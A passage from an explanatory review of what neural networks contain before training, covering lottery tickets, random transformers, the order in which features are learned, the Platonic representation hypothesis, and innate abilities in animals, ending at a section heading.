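Whether networks approach lazy training as they widen depends on how the designer scales the output. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, Chizat and colleagues divided the sum of the units' outputs by either √m or m. Dividing by √m made wide networks train lazily and generalize worse as m grew, while dividing by m kept the features changing during training and the test error fairly close to zero. The usual starting weights for deep networks also lead to lazy training if the layers are wide enough, but Chizat and colleagues argue that networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

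In 2026 experiments by Das and colleagues, test accuracy fell as the starting weights grew. This closely resembles lazy training, which would explain why the networks with large starting weights fitted the training images but generalized poorly. With slow SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, while Adam and related optimizers brought the weights to a similar size wherever they started. But the overall size of the weights does not show whether the features changed. A direct test would need to compare what the units respond to before and after training.

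### Lottery tickets

Another way to study what a network has at the start is to remove most of it. Engineers have long known that they can prune a trained network by deleting its smallest weights, with little loss of accuracy. Pruned networks are usually hard to train from new random weights, but Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they train well if each remaining weight is reset to its initial value. They train the full network, delete a fraction of the weights, starting with the smallest, reset the rest and repeat. In their tests on small images, the resulting subnetworks, which they call winning tickets, had no more than 10–20% of the original weights.

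In a 266,000-weight network trained on handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation error 38% earlier than the full network. With the same connections but new starting values, the ticket took 2.5 times as long as it had with the original values and ended half a percentage point less accurate, so the particular starting values mattered. The pattern of connections also helped on its own in two of the smaller convolutional networks, where tickets with new starting values kept or improved their accuracy under moderate pruning.

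These results do not show that ordinary training works by finding a ticket, which Frankle and Carbin proposed as an "untested conjecture". Their tickets are also not ready-made features, because every weight in a ticket is trained, and an earlier full training run determines which weights it contains.

Later work has made the initial values look less important. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) recounts that researchers found tickets in larger networks, including transformers, by resetting the weights to their values after several training steps rather than at initialization. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, note that this weakens the idea that a ticket is a set of lucky starting values, because early training has already moved the network to a more favourable point. *Bayesian Lottery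 Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studies networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight, and reports that winning tickets generally beat random ones. In two standard image networks, however, shuffling the surviving connections within each layer, or redrawing their weights, gave about the same accuracy as the winning ticket. The useful information in those two networks' tickets may have been mostly how many weights to keep in each layer.

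### Good subnetworks without weight training

A stronger version of the hypothesis requires no weight training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method called edge-popup, which leaves the weights at their random values, trains a score for each connection and keeps the connections with high scores. In a random Wide ResNet-50, edge-popup found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller design, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers call such a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket.

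Mathematicians have worked out how large a random network must be to contain one. Take a target layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs. A result by Pensia and colleagues, restated by Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, guarantees that pruning a random two-layer network can reproduce the target to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − ε, if its hidden layer has at least

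$$n \ge C\, d_1 \log\frac{2 d_1 d_2}{\varepsilon}$$

units, where C is a constant. The logarithm makes accuracy cheap. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, cutting the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires only about a quarter more width.

The proof relies on sums of subsets. As a simplified example, suppose the target has a weight of 0.37 and the random network has 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 to replace it. Those numbers have about a million subsets, and at least one will almost certainly have a sum very close to 0.37. Each additional number doubles the count of subsets, so the error shrinks exponentially.

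Otsuka and colleagues extended the result to attention, the operation in a transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. Attention compares positions by multiplying two sets of weights, called queries and keys, and two random matrices contain enough subsets of weights for their product to copy the target's. The same argument covers whole transformers without normalization layers. In a small synthetic test, the error fell roughly as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$ with width $n$, halving about every 12 units. The team also ran edge-popup on random GPT-2 models of three sizes, using text from Wikipedia. Making the query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as the proof suggests, lowered the prediction error and brought it closer to that of trained models.

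In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) froze the random weights of vision transformers and trained a gate on each weight. The gates take values between 0 and 1 during training and end up either open or shut. On CIFAR-10, a Swin-T transformer reached 80% accuracy with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for a trained one. A ViT-base reached 76% with 90% of its weights removed, compared with 85.09% for a version that another group had trained, pruned by 30% and trained again. The strong tickets in these transformers, which are subnetworks of untrained weights, are therefore well above chance in accuracy but noticeably below trained networks.

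### Choosing is a kind of learning

The forum essay *What is there in the neural network before learning happens ?* draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis to describe training as "more like excavation than creation". On this view, the good network exists before training begins, and training removes what surrounds it.

The existence theorems cannot support that view, because they hold for every target. A random network wide enough to contain an accurate digit classifier also contains one that labels every digit wrongly and one that computes nothing of interest. Leibniz's marble had veins that marked out Hercules and not some other figure. The theorems describe something closer to a uniform block, which contains every statue up to a certain size and favours none of them. (Random networks do have veins of a sort in their bias towards simple functions, but that is a separate result with its own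 evidence.)

The choice of connections singles out the accurate classifier, and making that choice requires data. The experiments in *Slot Machines* (2021) let us calculate how much information such a choice can hold. Training selects one of K fixed random values for each connection. With two values per connection, the 300-100 network for handwritten digits, also used by Frankle and Carbin, reached 97.0% on test images. With eight, it reached 98.2%. Choosing between two values for each of 266,000 weights can encode 266,000 bits, while the correct labels for all 60,000 training images take about 199,000 bits. The selection alone could therefore hold all the information in the labels, although the network did not simply store them, since it also did well on new images.

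The method of selection also suggests that training does more than excavate features that were already there. Tsayag and Lindenbaum give each weight one adjustable number and tune these numbers on labelled images with Adam, which is in effect ordinary training with a restricted set of possible changes. An experimenter who knew only the random weights, and had no labels, could not tell which connections to keep. Excavation would be a fair description if a few bits of choice could bring out a complex skill, as when a short prompt makes a pretrained model do something it otherwise would not. But the strong tickets found so far come from choices about every connection.

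### Does ordinary training select?

Gradient descent can change every weight, but it may still mostly strengthen features that were nearly right at the start. Bebchuk and Shavit built a network simple enough to check this. Its inputs are true-or-false variables, and it has to answer yes if all four variables in any one of several groups are true. They undid a mixing step at the input to see how each hidden unit responded to the original variables. A unit with positive weights on all four variables in a group acts as a detector for that group. They then counted how many of each random unit's weights had the wrong sign before training.

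Detectors tended to form on units that were already nearly right before training. Training completed some of these precursors and rejected others, and rejection was more common on units that already served several groups. In one run, the fully trained network scored 97.8%. Keeping only the 25% of connections with the largest trained weights and resetting them to their random starting values gave 85.6% with no further training, and training this reduced network raised its score to 96.3%. However, retrained reduced networks often put a group's detector on a different unit, so the starting values provided suitable places for detectors to form rather than finished detectors.

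Chance explains why the precursors were so common. If the signs of the random weights are like coin flips, a unit has all four signs right for a given group with probability 1/16, and at most one wrong with probability 5/16. In a network of 32 hidden units, about two units per group start with all four signs right, and about ten start with at most one wrong. For a feature that depended on 40 signs, only about one unit in a trillion would start with all of them right. Selection is therefore a plausible explanation for small, simple features, but a much less plausible one for large features unless training assembles them from smaller parts. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice, and leave open how far it extends to larger models.

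### Transformers with random insides

Zhong and Andreas tested whether random transformers contain useful computations even when no weights are removed. They froze all the middle layers at their random values and trained only the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each input symbol and position, and the matrix that turns the final activity into a prediction. All the models in the table have two layers, and width is the number of values that represent each position.

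| Task (accuracy, %) | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | All weights, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | All weights, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding a marked item in a list | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 |

A wide random transformer thus matched the trained one on these tasks, while narrow ones did badly. Training only the output matrix failed, with 0.4% accuracy on new sums modulo 199, so the random layers did not already contain answers that a readout could extract. Training had to find a way to represent the input that made the random layers perform the right computation. For modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they also do in fully trained networks. Training built this new representation,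 even though the layers that operate on it are random.

The random layers could do this only where the task needed few dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained embeddings to make a random transformer imitate another small transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 and then 32. Models with random inner layers were also poor at storing arbitrary facts. They memorized 4.5% of a set of random number triples, while fully trained models memorized 80.5%. Having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the gap, because the random models also stored less per trained weight (0.41 bits, against 2.88).

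Prompts can steer a random transformer as well. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with entirely random weights, including its embeddings, can reproduce a classical estimator when given a suitable prompt. The estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to those closest to the query. Attention computes this kind of weighted average, so the architecture supplies the method, and the prompt has to supply the information specific to the function being approximated.

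Random transformers' results on language fall between their results on arithmetic and memorization. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trained weights reached a prediction loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. A loss of 2.64 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely next tokens (the pieces of text the model predicts), and a loss of 1.35 to choosing among about four. A fully trained model of width 32, with 0.7 million weights, did as well as the random one. The random model's sentences were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they soon became incoherent ("Max are very bad and Max"). Adding more random layers did not help.

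These models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about modern language models. Still, the gap shows that even for simple stories, training the layers achieves much more than a good encoding of words. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually refines the mechanisms that the random layers already contain or replaces them with different ones. The final scores can't settle this because both processes could produce the same accuracy.

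## Do separate networks form the same representations in the same order?

If networks with the same data and architecture form the same features from different random starting weights, those features probably depend more on the data and architecture than on the starting weights. If the features differ, chance or the history of training must matter. The order in which features appear is a good place to start, because there is an exact formula for it in one simple kind of network.

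### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies deep linear networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. A single layer could compute the same functions, but the second layer changes how learning proceeds. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and must predict its properties.

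Any table of items and properties breaks down into patterns that link some items to some properties. One pattern might contrast animals, which move, with plants, which have roots. A pattern's strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. (Mathematicians call the breakdown a singular value decomposition.) The network's learned version of the pattern has a strength a, which is the product of two weights, one per layer. If the weights start small and equal, a grows at the rate

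$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s-a)$$

where τ is a unit of training time that gets longer as the training steps get smaller. Growth is fast only if there is error left to correct and the network has already learned some of the pattern. Starting from $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the network half learns a pattern of strength 3 after about 1.33τ and a pattern of strength 1 after about 3.45τ. At 2τ it has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. In a single-layer network the rate is (s − a)/τ, with no factor of a, so both patterns reach half strength at about 0.69τ. The order therefore depends on both the data and the network's depth.

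For example, a network might learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). These properties form four patterns. The pattern shared by all four items has a strength of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose 1 each. By the formula, the network half learns the shared pattern at 1.49τ, the contrast between animals and plants at 2.15τ, and the other two contrasts at 3.45τ, so it learns broad categories before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues proved that this order occurs whenever the items' properties come from a branching process like evolution, because broader branches always produce stronger patterns.

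The same example produces a kind of temporary error that a single-layer network never makes. Once the network has separated animals from plants but not yet canaries from salmon, it generalizes the canary's ability to fly to both animals. Although no training example shows a salmon flying, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 (where 1 means yes) before falling back to zero.

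Saxe and colleagues compare these results with child development. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with long plateaus and abrupt reorganizations, and they sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The comparison is between the shapes of learning curves, so it doesn't show that brains learn by the same rule. The theory fits less easily with the finding that people learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", faster than "animal" or "robin", because simple branching data always favour the broadest category. The theory can produce a middle-level advantage only if categories at that level are unusually unlike one another.

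The data also determine whether a network learns a category at all. Suppose $K_o$ of $N_o$ objects tend to share $K_f$ of $N_f$ features, and everything else is noise. The category is learnable only if

$$\text{SNR}\times\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

where SNR measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. With an SNR of 1 and a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a category of 40 objects and 40 features just passes, at 1.26. One of 30 and 30 fails, at 0.71.

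### What the random start can change

Saxe and colleagues call the small random start a *tabula rasa*. In the terms used earlier, the network learns from scratch but is not a blank slate, because it is strongly biased towards the strongest patterns in the data. The starting weights therefore have little influence over the order of learning. The pattern of strength 1 would need a head start of about 65 to 1 to be learned before the pattern of strength 3. But when two patterns are equally strong, any head start determines which is learned first. In the example above, one network might first separate the canary from the salmon, while another might first separate the oak from the rose.

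The starting weights also affect which hidden units carry which information, because the solution determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. The distance between the canary and the salmon in the hidden layer will be the same in two networks, but one network may have a single unit that responds to animals while the other spreads the same information over several. With larger starting weights, as in lazy training, even the distances can differ, because the solution then allows stretching as well as rotation.

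### Stages in language models

Text has strong and weak patterns too. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) say that small transformers first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, then more complex structures such as induction and matching nested parentheses.

Induction completes a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the model predicts "Lovelace", even if the name never appeared in its training data. This takes two attention steps. In an early layer, one attention head labels each token with the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the label "Ada". In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, searches for a label that matches the current token and copies the token carrying that label. The second step is useless without the first, which may help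 explain why models learn induction after simple word pairs, and rather suddenly. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form within a short window early in training, during which models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text.

Grokking is a more extreme delay. Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as modular addition. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network in 2023 and found that the general method, based on the circular arrangement of numbers described earlier, had been developing well before this jump. The linear formula behaves the same way. At 2τ the weak pattern has already grown about fiftyfold, but it is still at only 5% of its final strength and hardly affects the output,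 so a jump in a score is poor evidence that a feature formed suddenly.

Singular learning theory offers a different account of stages. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every setting of the weights and update it as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability Z of the region around a solution u follows

$$-\log Z \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

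where ℓ(u) is the loss per example and λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. It describes how much room there is around a solution. If one accepts a slightly higher loss, up to ε above the minimum, the volume of acceptable weights grows roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. When two weights must each have an exact value, λ is 1. When only their product matters, as in the two-weight network above, a whole curve of settings works equally well and λ is 1/2. Simpler solutions have lower λ and take up more room.

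The two terms grow at different speeds, so the learner can switch from one solution to another as it sees more examples. Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example than a complex one's, but its λ is 5 lower. After 1,000 examples the learner strongly favours the simple solution, because the penalty for its extra errors is 10 and its advantage in complexity is about 35. At about 4,200 examples the two cancel, and beyond that the learner favours the complex solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be the one its developers did not intend. The mathematics covers Bayesian learners, and it is a hypothesis that gradient descent favours the same solutions in the same order. Researchers can, however, estimate λ at saved checkpoints of an ordinary training run, and Hoogland and colleagues used changes in λ to divide the training of small transformers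 into stages.

Two studies from 2025 followed development through larger runs. Ge and colleagues tracked individual features across the pretraining checkpoints of language models and found that most began to form around a particular point, with more complex ones appearing later. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty pretraining runs across ten random seeds and five model sizes, the largest with 410 million weights. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the data. Development was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. These models are small by current standards, and a shared broad sequence doesn't mean that each feature forms at the same point in every run.

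A 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda suggests that networks may vary at that finer level. They trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, of which modular addition is the simplest case. All the networks learned solutions from one family, but the particular solutions and the order in which they appeared varied arbitrarily between runs. Many of these solutions work about equally well, so the data barely favor one over another. The linear theory likewise predicts that networks learn patterns in a fixed order when the patterns differ in strength and in a random order when they don't.

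### Early data can leave lasting structure

The order of learning also matters because what a network learns first can limit what it learns later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image networks on blurred photographs and then switched to sharp ones. Networks switched early recovered, but those switched late stayed less accurate than networks trained on sharp images throughout, even after ample further training. Starting with upside-down images did not cause lasting harm. The researchers called the sensitive stretch of training a critical learning period.

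A small extension of the linear model shows one way this can happen. Give the network two inputs that always carry the same information, each with its own pair of weights. The two learned strengths add up to the output, so they share one error:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a_i\,(s - a_1 - a_2)$$

While both inputs are present, their strengths grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them stays constant. With s = 1 and equal starts of 0.001, each ends at 0.5. If the second input is instead blank until the first strength reaches 0.9, the second strength is still 0.001 when its input arrives, and the two end at about 0.999 and 0.001. The output is correct in both cases, so no error remains to make the network use its second input. The network would then fail if the first input did. Weight decay removed the effect of the starting scale in the image networks discussed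 earlier, but it doesn't help here because it shrinks both strengths by the same percentage, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

This mechanism produces one kind of lasting effect, but it doesn't fully explain the blur experiment, where the later images contained information the earlier ones lacked. Still, in both cases the final network depends on the order of its data as well as their content.

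### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks could develop differently and still end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper treats images and text as such shadows.

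Because individual units need not match, Huh and colleagues compare relations between items. They show the same n items to networks A and B and list each item's k nearest neighbours inside each network. The similarity score is the average overlap between the two lists:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weaker models did. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models pictures and the language models the captions. They then scored each pair of models by the fraction of nearest neighbours the two shared. The score rose with the language models' skill at predicting text, but reached only 0.16. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, this means that two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest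 neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and a bias towards simple functions steers them to the same one. They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Some training methods teach a network to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. The best such network gives any two observations a similarity of

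$$K(x_a, x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

plus a constant. If two observations occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do, so a vision model and a language model arrive at the same K.

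Huh and colleagues give a real example using colours. They worked out how colours relate from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models, and both layouts roughly matched the way people perceive colours. But most pictures and texts do not correspond one to one. Many captions can fit the same photograph, and no photograph can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." Huh and colleagues accept that such differences limit how closely image and text representations can agree, but they do not know whether this limit matters in practice. They also note that engineers often try to imitate human reasoning and choose designs that suit the available hardware, so models may be converging partly because engineers make similar choices.

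### What the similarity scores measure

Much of the work since then concerns how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no similarity to find. If models describe each item with thousands of numbers and are compared on only a thousand items, two unrelated models will seem to match somewhat by chance. Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a pair of models with 12 and 32 layers has 384 chances to match by luck.

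To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one model, so that the picture of a dog goes with the caption of a bridge, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They count agreement only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction greatly weakened the trend in scores that use the distances between all items. The correlation between linear CKA, a common score of this kind, and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

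*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and use them. The team therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they found the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models had in common. After the same correction, this score also rose with capability, which rules out the idea that only small neighbourhoods converge. Agreement weakened at both scales when the team required shared links to have similar lengths. Some of these requirements were very strict. At the middle of three settings, a link whose length differed by 10% between models counted for almost nothing.

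*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines what "nearest neighbour" means when there are only 1,024 items to choose from. A car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, the language model finds a caption about the same make, and the two no longer agree.

| Compared with | Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Shared nearest neighbour, k = 1 |
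|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the method alone does not explain the drop. Vision–language agreement also held steady when k grew in proportion to the collection, which makes the test equally coarse at every size. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the neighbour agreement that remained after Gröger's correction to broad categories that both kinds of model recognize. This is compatible with You and colleagues' findings, since two models can link the same clusters of items but arrange the items within each cluster differently.

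The trend Huh and colleagues found, in which more capable language models agree more with vision models, also weakened. Among 55 language models, the recent ones did not follow the trend when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, and they followed it partly on two measures closer to text prediction. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

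### Is it reality they share?

Even a perfect match between networks' representations would not settle what the networks have converged on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that reality in Huh and colleagues' model is a sequence of events, not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. A defender of the Platonic explanation could reply that the models converge on knowledge of how events are distributed, though the paper objects that Huh and colleagues say nothing about such knowledge.

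*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. A pattern that responds to horses may also respond to cows seen at dusk, and we can't determine from correlation whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow at dusk". Two networks could match perfectly because they confuse the same things. The paper recommends looking at how a network uses a representation in a task, which fits the definition of representation used here. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be approaching.

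Vafa and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can predict well without learning the true law. They trained transformers on simulated planetary orbits until the models predicted positions very accurately. When the researchers adapted the models to related problems, the models failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and the force law implied by their predictions made no physical sense. If two such models agreed, their shared training data would be enough to explain it, whether or not either had captured the process behind the data.

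### The same outputs from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function. Each takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture, and one can draw each hidden unit's output the same way. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Over many generations, with no fixed target, they arrived at a skull. The researchers converted this network to ordinary layers, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull.

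The two networks produce pictures that look identical. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and later units reuse it, with separate units for features such as the mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until the final output. Changing single weights in the bred network sometimes opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, while every such change in the trained network distorts the picture in no meaningful way. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organization unified and factored because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. They call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled. Looking at the trained network's activity along different axes did not reveal a hidden order.

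Differences like this would matter most when a network has to learn something new. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that Picbreeder networks adapt easily and handle continual learning well, and proposes an extra training objective to encourage the same organization in other networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links this organization to keeping old skills while learning new ones.

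Whether large language models are fractured in this way is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural hints. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models rarely make such mistakes. Kumar and colleagues reply that good behaviour does not rule out fracture, as the skull shows. That is true, but it also means behaviour can't confirm fracture. Huh and colleagues' first argument gives a reason to expect less fracture in large models, because fewer internal arrangements can handle most human writing than can produce a single picture. Deciding between these views requires looking inside large models trained along different routes, as well as comparing their scores.

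### Data, architecture, seed and history

The best evidence that data shape representations comes from changing the training data while keeping the architecture the same. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, matched those of language models unusually well, and that the match weakened after further training on labelled photographs alone. Comparisons between types of data also suggest a large effect. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the images within a category almost identically based on the images' captions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, while the match between vision and language models was weaker. But those language models probably share most of their design as well as much of their training text, so their high correlations can't be attributed to the data alone.

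Networks trained on different data can still form similar representations. Huh and colleagues describe an older experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the first layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. A network trained on objects and one trained on scenes still worked when joined, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. The data and the architecture both favored edge detection, since natural photographs are full of edges and both networks used small local filters that suit detecting them. Where the two influences can be separated, architecture has an effect of its own, as with the activation functions tested by Teney and colleagues. The linear network also stops learning in stages if its second layer of weights is removed.

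The seed seems to matter least for broad structure. Renumbering a network's hidden units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 40 units can be renumbered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights often match closely once their units are renumbered to line up. The seed's remaining effect is on which solution a network learns when several fit the data about equally well, as in the group-arithmetic networks. That choice can affect what the network does outside the training data, as in the three-bit problem.

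None of these three causes explains the difference between the two skull networks. They had the same architecture and produced the same outputs, and different random starting weights are unlikely to explain so large a contrast. One network developed through a long series of simpler pictures that people found interesting, while the other was trained directly on the final image. The experiment with blurred photographs showed a similar but weaker effect of training history. Knowing a language model's training text and architecture would therefore probably be enough to predict its broad categories and the rough order in which they formed, but not how it organizes the details.

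## What do animals start with, and how far does the comparison hold?

A network's training history can affect how it organizes what it learns. An animal has two such histories, the evolution of its species and its own life, and scientists disagree about how much each contributes to the animal's abilities. Some compare evolution to pretraining, which would make a newborn animal comparable to a base model.

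### Abilities that appear early

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals can do too much too soon after birth to have learned it all. A colt can walk within hours, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders start life ready to hunt. Image networks of the time needed far more labelled examples than children get. One that answered questions about pictures learned from more than ten million. A child would need an answer every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year. Many researchers concluded that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience, but Zador thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because many animals are competent before they have had much experience of any kind.

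Early competence could still reflect very fast learning, so his example of deer mice is stronger evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have copied the burrows from the animals that raised them.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and they reproduce sooner. Learning is an advantage only if it leads to better adult performance, for instance where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees,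 but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

Most real cases mix innate and learned structure. Each place cell in a rodent's hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular location, and together these cells form a map. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map is learned.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a similar case for human thought. In her theory of core knowledge, infants have a few separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and later learning builds on them. Much of the evidence relies on infants looking longer at things that are new to them. In 1983 Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. The infants then looked longer at two short rods with a gap than at one complete rod, as if they had taken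 the two visible ends for a single object. But in later experiments by Slater and colleagues, newborns showed the opposite preference. So at least this part of object perception seems to develop in the first months, through learning, maturation or both.

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, and researchers can control everything they see, which is impossible with human infants. In 2005 Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made only of moving dots. The chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal, even when that animal was a cat. They seem to inherit a rough detector for animal movement that usually leads them to their mother, though they still have to learn what she looks like.

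Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only objects were images on screens. Chicks that had seen a single virtual object from a limited range of angles could later recognize it from new ones. Later work from the same laboratory suggests that much of this ability comes from learning rather than innate knowledge of objects. Chicks did not develop it if the object's image had changed abruptly instead of smoothly. In 2023 Pandey, Wood and Wood trained vision transformers on simulations of what such chicks would have seen. Starting from random weights, the transformers also learned to recognize the object from new angles. A learner can thus generalize well from very little experience without an inborn concept of an object, if its learning rule suits the way images change over time.

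### The genome cannot list the connections

Whatever an animal inherits has to fit in its genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each carries at most two bits, which gives a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. Zador compares this with the size of a full wiring diagram. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out the target of one connection from 10¹¹ candidates takes about 37 bits, so the diagram requires

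$$10^{14} \times \log_2(10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if every letter described wiring and all the connections had the same strength.

The problem disappears for a small enough animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Each connection takes a little over eight bits to specify, so the whole wiring diagram takes about seven kilobytes. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

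The calculation shows that the genome can't store an arbitrary list of a human brain's connections, but it can still specify highly ordered wiring, which has a short description. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" fits in one sentence and can wire a grid of any size. Zador suspects that being limited to short descriptions is useful, because compact rules are more likely to work in new circumstances. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) applies this idea to artificial networks.

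### Activity before the eyes open

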